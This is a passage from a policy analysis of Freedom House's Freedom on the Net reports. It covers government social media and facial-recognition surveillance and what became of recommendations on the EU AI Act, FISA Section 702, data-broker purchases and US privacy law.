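The scoring reflects this difference only in part. The United States received full marks, 6 out of 6, on the indicator for online mobilization, even though Freedom House acknowledges in the accompanying text that surveillance of social media has sometimes undermined activism. It also cites a lawsuit in which the Minneapolis branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organization, alleged in April 2023 that police surveillance of Black activists' social media had violated their constitutional rights. The case is pending, but a court could test the allegation against internal police records, which is rarely possible in Russia or China.

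The US section on C5 contains nothing on facial recognition by police. The omission is defensible because the indicator concerns surveillance of internet activities, but Freedom House included street and metro cameras under the same indicator for Russia. A reader who compares the two sections could wrongly conclude that US police don't use facial recognition.

The later editions are more critical. In the 2025 edition, Freedom House's *United States* reports that federal authorities expanded digital surveillance after the change of government in January 2025. Hendrix and Jahangir summarize the 2026 edition as finding mass surveillance of online activists by federal authorities. They list this among the reasons for the country's score of 73, along with the prosecution of journalists who covered protests against immigration enforcement in Minnesota. The score was also 73 in 2025, so either the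 new finding did not lower it or gains elsewhere offset the loss.

Independent reporting on ICE is consistent with the 2023 essay. In 2025 the agency asked private contractors for information about running a round-the-clock social media monitoring program, according to Techdirt's *How ICE's Plan To Monitor Social Media Threatens Not Just Privacy* (2025). Such a request tests the market without committing the agency to a purchase. YAC News' *ICE sought real-time social media watch and daily logs of criticism* (2026) reported that ICE had asked contractors to watch nine platforms in real time and log criticism every day, and had then hired Amivero on an order worth up to $8.19 million. YAC News is a small outlet, so the details need confirmation. If they are right, the US government has paid for something close to what the essay described, although a contract does not show what happens to the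 people whose criticism is logged.

### Myanmar, where informants were enough

Myanmar's military government committed some of the worst abuses described in the 2023 edition without any reported use of AI. It detained people after tips in Telegram groups. In July 2022 it executed Kyaw Min Yu, an activist better known as Ko Jimmy, whom it had arrested over prodemocracy posts on social media.

An informant can connect a social media account to a person, which is the hardest part of monitoring. A neighbor or former classmate may recognize a voice, street or nickname that a classifier would not. Using informants costs little and does not require a large database of faces, but they can report only people they know or happen to notice. They may also use their reports to settle private scores. The military could have used AI in other cases without anyone reporting it, but informants are enough to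 explain these detentions. The severity of repression is therefore a poor guide to how much AI a government uses. Moscow has one of the largest camera networks in the evidence, yet police there released Maksimova after a few hours.

### The 2019 figure

In Freedom on the Net 2019, Freedom House included a chapter on social media surveillance and counted the countries worldwide with advanced monitoring programs. It found that 89 percent of internet users lived in such countries, as The Washington Times (2019) reported. The newspaper described their posts as "likely monitored", which is easy to misread as meaning that governments read nearly everyone's posts.

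The 89 percent figure counts everyone who lives in a country with a monitoring program, whether or not the program collects their posts. A small police unit with a software subscription could add a whole population to the total. Large countries also have the most effect on it. China had 1.07 billion internet users by the end of 2022, more than a quarter of the 3.8 billion people online worldwide in 2019, so classifying China affects the percentage more than classifying dozens of small states. The figure is good evidence that monitoring programs were widespread before generative AI, but it doesn't measure how many people were watched, how much of the work was automated or how many arrests followed.

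Freedom House had already published a count of these programs, and updating it with the same definition would have shown whether they had spread by 2023. Without that comparison, the essay's statement that AI has increased the scale of digital repression has no baseline for surveillance.

### Comparing 2023 with the smaller 2026 edition

Such comparisons are harder with the latest edition because it covers fewer countries. *Freedom on the Net 2025* (2025) covered 72 countries. At the launch of the 2026 edition, Kian Vesteinsson of Freedom House said that it analyzed 38 countries with about 71 percent of the world's internet users (reported by Hendrix). The 2023 edition covered 70 countries with 88 percent. The share of users fell much less than the number of countries, so the 2026 edition kept most of the large countries and lost mainly smaller ones.

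Raw counts of countries are therefore no longer comparable. In 2026, policymakers in 10 of the 38 countries proposed, passed or implemented age checks for social media or other non-pornographic content. That is 26 percent of the sample, a larger share than the 16 countries, or 23 percent, where people used generative AI to distort information in 2023. Percentages only partly solve this problem, because Freedom House did not choose the 38 countries at random. A practice common in small states could seem to decline because those states are no longer in the study.

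Russia, China, Myanmar, Iran and the United States remain in the 2026 edition, so readers can still follow their scores over time. The explanations are harder to compare, because a shorter summary written by staff has less room for cases like the Russia Day detentions, which appear in one sentence of a long C5 section with its own footnotes. If the 2026 text on a country mentions no arrests through facial recognition, police may have stopped making them, or the text may omit them.

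## The privacy and surveillance recommendations and what became of them

Most of Freedom House's remedies for AI surveillance are older than the AI boom. Its main essay argues that where AI only worsens existing problems, governments should fully carry out existing solutions, such as limiting the data companies collect and reforming surveillance law. Evidence from Iran and China supports this approach, since police there could find people through phone records, which a ban on facial recognition would not affect.

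### What Freedom House asks for

The recommendation to "combat disproportionate government surveillance" is based on a framework that civil society groups, industry leaders and scholars agreed on, called the International Principles on the Application of Human Rights to Communications Surveillance. The framework requires all such surveillance to be legal, necessary and proportionate. Broadly, the surveillance must be allowed by a clear public law, be the least intrusive method that would work, and bring a benefit that justifies the loss of privacy. Freedom House wants governments to apply the same test to AI-driven and biometric tools, spyware, software that extracts data from phones, and social media monitoring. Including social media is significant because agencies often treat public posts as free for anyone to collect, and under this test they would need a good reason to collect them.

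The recommendation to "safeguard personal data" is mainly about privacy law. Freedom House asks for data minimization (collecting and keeping only what a specific purpose requires), purpose limitation (not reusing data for other purposes) and independent regulators with the money and expertise to enforce both. It also asks companies to collect less health, biometric and location data and to limit what third parties can do with it. This would restrict government surveillance indirectly, since an agency cannot buy or demand data that no company holds.

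### From an identity card to an arrest

Suppose a woman is photographed for a national identity card at 18 and joins a protest at 25. Police match her face in a video of the march to her photo in the identity register and learn her name. Several of the rules could prevent this, but each probably has a way around it.

| Step | Rule that could stop it | How it could still go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| The card agency stores her face template in a central register | Data minimization: a chip on the card could hold the only copy | The agency says it needs a register to catch people who apply twice |
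| Police get access to the register | Purpose limitation: she gave her photograph to get a card | The law lists public security as a purpose, or exempts the police |
| Police search for her face | Necessity and proportionality: attending a peaceful protest is no reason to identify her | Police cite a crime at the march, or a ban on the march itself |
| Police keep her name on file | Data minimization, enforced by a regulator | The regulator has no power to inspect security files |

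The exemptions in a data protection law matter as much as its rules. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which many countries have copied, does not cover the policing of crime, for which the EU has a separate directive. It also lets member states restrict people's data rights for public security. Freedom House does not specify how narrow such exemptions should be or who should decide whether one applies. If the police decide for themselves, purpose limitation will rarely stop them from reusing data collected for something else.

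Data minimization is the most durable protection in this example. A new government can repeal a limit on police access in a day, but if the register holds no face templates, the government must first collect them from millions of people.

Governments in democracies also reuse data in this way. *Vectors for Federal Access to Personal Data* (Bowman and Dwyer, 2026) describes a March 2025 executive order that directed US agencies to gain access to data from state programs that receive federal money. Later that year, the administration gave ICE access to state data from Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, though patients had provided their details to get medical care.

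### The EU AI Act

EU negotiators were still working on the AI Act when Freedom House published the 2023 edition. Freedom House asked them to ban the use of AI in technologies with a well-known record of violating people's rights, and named facial recognition, predictive policing and real-time biometric identification. Read literally, the recommendation would also ban unlocking a phone with facial recognition, which Freedom House probably did not intend.

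The final Act, adopted in 2024, partly meets each request. Its Article 5 lists the banned practices, and the bans have applied since February 2025.

| Request | What Article 5 bans | What police may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition | Building face databases by indiscriminately scraping the internet or camera footage | Search recorded footage against a database they hold lawfully |
| Predictive policing | Predicting from profiling alone that a person will commit a crime | Use software to support an assessment already based on facts about a crime |
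| Real-time biometric identification | Police use in public places | Use it for the purposes listed below |

The EU AI Act's ban on predictive policing applies only where the risk assessment is based solely on profiling, according to Taylor Wessing's *Prohibited AI systems under the EU AI Act* (2025). Still, the European Commission's original proposal had no such ban. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), an academic paper, finds that the final Act contains more prohibitions than the Commission first planned and credits civil society groups with an important role in protecting fundamental rights.

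Police may use real-time identification in public for three purposes, whose wording Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* reproduces:

- searching for particular victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, or for missing people
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack
- finding or identifying suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

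National law must also authorize the use, with limits on time, place and the people sought. According to an online guide also titled *Prohibited AI Practices*, police must normally complete a fundamental rights impact assessment and get permission from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency, they can start without permission but must request it within 24 hours.

These exceptions reflect the case that police forces make for regulated use. Officers have long carried photographs of wanted people, and software lets them check far more faces in the time they have to find a kidnapped child or a violent suspect. London's Metropolitan Police, which is outside the EU, uses live facial recognition from vans and credits it with hundreds of arrests a year. Supporters also argue that a logged, court-approved search is easier to review than an officer's memory. This is a serious argument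 against a total ban, which would also prevent searches that most people would approve of. The main objection is that the same equipment can serve other purposes if someone changes the list of faces, so the safety of the exceptions depends on the courts and police that apply them. Authorities in Moscow, for example, used the city's cameras to find activists and then men avoiding mobilization.

Even in the EU, police might lawfully identify the woman in the identity-card example. The ban on real-time identification would not apply because they searched a recording, and the ban on scraping would not apply because they did not build the register that way. The Act treats searches of recordings as high-risk but does not ban them outright. It prohibits untargeted searches with no link to a crime and requires a court or another authority to approve most others, but police need no approval to first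 identify a suspect from facts directly linked to an offense. A government could create that link by making the protest illegal. In March 2025, Hungary's parliament passed a law that let the authorities ban Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended anyway. Attendance was a minor offense, far below the four-year threshold for real-time identification, so whether the Act permits these searches depends partly on how soon after filming police carry them out.

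The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems in law enforcement and several other fields from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For high-risk AI built into regulated products, the rules apply from August 2028. The amendment kept the existing bans and added two, which apply from 2 December 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. The new bans concern sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material, not surveillance.

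### Section 702

Freedom House asked Congress to reform or repeal Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and Executive Order 12333, a presidential order that governs much intelligence collection abroad. Section 702 let intelligence agencies collect the calls, emails and messages of foreigners abroad from American communications companies. A special court approved the program once a year without reviewing each target, and there were 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community. When a target writes to an American, the agencies collect that message too, and the FBI can later search for the American's communications without a warrant.

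In April 2024 Congress renewed the section for two years and amended it heavily. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) describes both new limits on the program and expansions of it. Congress required a supervisor or lawyer to approve most FBI searches for information about Americans, though it did not require a warrant. Most searches for politicians and news organizations now need approval from the FBI's deputy director. Congress also removed the government's option to resume collecting messages that merely mention a target, a practice the law had generally prohibited since 2018. But it expanded the program to cover drug trafficking and required more companies to cooperate, including many with access to communications equipment.

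The FBI's searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The intelligence director's office says the number "slightly increased" in 2025, although it rose by 34 percent. The law does not explain all of the overall fall, because it partly codified approval procedures the FBI already had. Under those procedures the FBI approves its own searches, while a warrant would require a judge's approval.

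Section 702 then expired on 12 June 2026, which formally gave Freedom House the repeal it had suggested, but the surveillance continues. The court had reportedly approved another year of collection in March, and existing orders remain valid until they expire, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, gives the end date as 17 March 2027. Without a new law, the government would then generally need a court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

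In late 2026, lawmakers disagreed about when to renew Section 702 as well as what the renewal should contain. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, proposed attaching a renewal to the annual defense bill before the new Congress takes office (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, also wanted to finish in 2026 because he expected the next Congress to pass "a very different 702". Senator Ron Wyden opposed a renewal without major reforms and told Sledge that he had never felt so close to achieving them. As of 18 November, nobody had decided whether the defense bill would include a Section 702 renewal.

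Repeal could also leave surveillance resting on presidential authority, as it does under Executive Order 12333, without the annual court review, which Freedom House would not welcome. In June, two Republican committee chairs, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. The warrant requirement that reformers want would protect only Americans. Even if reform succeeded, foreigners would have much less protection than Freedom House's principles call for, because its legal, necessary and proportionate test applies to them too.

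### Government purchases from data brokers

Data brokers collect and sell information about people who are not their customers. Some of this information comes from code inside weather apps and games, and some comes from online advertising auctions, which can broadcast a phone's location thousands of times a day. In 2018 the US Supreme Court ruled that police needed a warrant to get 127 days of a person's location records from a phone company. An agency can buy similar data from a broker without a warrant, and Freedom House wanted Congress to close this loophole.

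The House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act by 219 to 199 in April 2024, but the bill stalled in the Senate. It would have stopped police and intelligence agencies from buying personal records from data brokers, and courts from admitting those records as evidence. It also covered "illegitimately obtained information", which could include photographs that a facial recognition company had copied from social media against the sites' rules. In 2025 Montana became the first state to pass a version of the bill, according to Bowman and Dwyer.

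Federal agencies still buy location data. Techdirt's *FBI Tells Senate It's Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data* (2026) covers FBI Director Kash Patel's confirmation of the practice to senators in March 2026. The Brennan Center (2026) lists the Drug Enforcement Administration, the Department of Homeland Security, the Defense Department and the tax authority among the other agencies that have reportedly bought it. Nobody outside government knows the total spent. Bowman and Dwyer's organization, the Center for Democracy & Technology, found 30 public contracts worth about $86 million in 2021. Bowman and Dwyer estimate that annual spending is at least in the hundreds of millions, but this is an informed guess because the known contracts account for only a small part of that amount.

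The Office of the Director of National Intelligence published its first report on intelligence agencies' purchases of commercial data in September 2026. Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, welcomes the new statistics but argues that they widen the transparency gap between intelligence agencies and federal law enforcement. Sherman wants Congress to require law enforcement agencies to disclose what data they buy and how they use it.

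This reform is now tied to the renewal of Section 702. POGO's *Closing the Data Broker Loophole* urges Congress to include a purchase ban in any renewal and names three bills that address the problem. One of them, S. 3893, would also require a warrant for searches of Section 702 data. If Congress renews the section unchanged in the defense bill, supporters of both reforms will lose their best leverage. POGO also argues that police could still get location data under a ban if they had a warrant.

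### A federal privacy law

Congress has not passed the comprehensive privacy law that Freedom House called urgent. The closest attempt, the American Privacy Rights Act of 2024, included data minimization, but it failed in the House after a committee canceled a vote on it. In April 2026, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) wrote that federal privacy laws generally do not regulate the commercial pooling of personal data or its sale to government agencies. Existing laws cover particular sectors or types of information.

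Freedom House had hoped that two consumer agencies would fill the gap in the meantime. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced in 2022 that it was considering rules on commercial surveillance, but it did not publish a proposed rule before the change of administration in January 2025. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau did propose a rule, in December 2024, that would have treated many data brokers as credit reporting companies and restricted what they could sell and to whom. It withdrew the proposal in May 2025. Agency rules were a weak substitute for a law because a new administration could abandon them without a vote in Congress.

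The 2024 federal privacy bill would have done little to restrict the government directly, because it exempted government bodies. It would not have covered a police face database, for example. It would have helped by leaving data brokers with less to sell.

### Governments that will not adopt the rules

All four requests concern the United States or the EU, but the most serious cases in the country reports come from Iran, Russia, China and Myanmar. Those governments have laws and courts that serve their security forces, and they have no reason to adopt a rule against identifying protesters. Freedom House offers three ways for democracies to influence them.

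Freedom on the Net 2023 also recommends that companies selling surveillance technology abroad publish an annual account of the human rights checks they make before a sale, what they require of resellers, how they spot customers who might use the product for repression, and which countries they sell to. Lists of countries would help researchers, who now depend on leaked contracts, but would not show which agency bought the product or what it did with it. The bigger problem is that some sellers are unlikely to follow an American nonprofit's advice, including two of Iran's reported suppliers, the Chinese company Tiandy and the Russian company NtechLab. Tiandy once advertised the IRGC as a customer, so publicity alone would not have deterred it.

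Freedom House also wants democracies to impose targeted sanctions on people who direct or carry out reprisals for online expression. Governments have already penalized two suppliers. The United States restricted exports to Tiandy in December 2022, partly over its dealings with the IRGC, and the EU sanctioned NtechLab in July 2023 for its part in Moscow's facial recognition system. Such measures can cut a company off from Western chips, customers and banks, but they cannot remove software that police have already installed. Sanctions on individuals work best against officials who travel or keep money abroad, which few metro police officers do. They also require evidence of who gave the orders, and in Iran it is often unclear whether a camera identified anyone. Like the indicator on penalties, the recommendation leaves out protesters who had posted nothing online.

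The third argument is that democracies should set a good example. Freedom House says its research shows that leaders of less free countries often cite the actions of democracies to justify repression. US agencies have since given those leaders more examples to cite. The Cato Institute's *The Federal Government Has a New Plan to Access Your Private Data*, an opinion article, says that ICE and the border agency have used purchased data against American citizens who were protesting the agencies' conduct.

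But Iran's government would want to find unveiled women whatever the FBI bought, and taking away its excuse would not change that. The American and European example probably matters more in countries that are still writing their first rules on facial recognition and may copy the EU's, including the exceptions. Another reason to adopt the recommendations is that they would protect people in the United States and Europe even if no other government followed.
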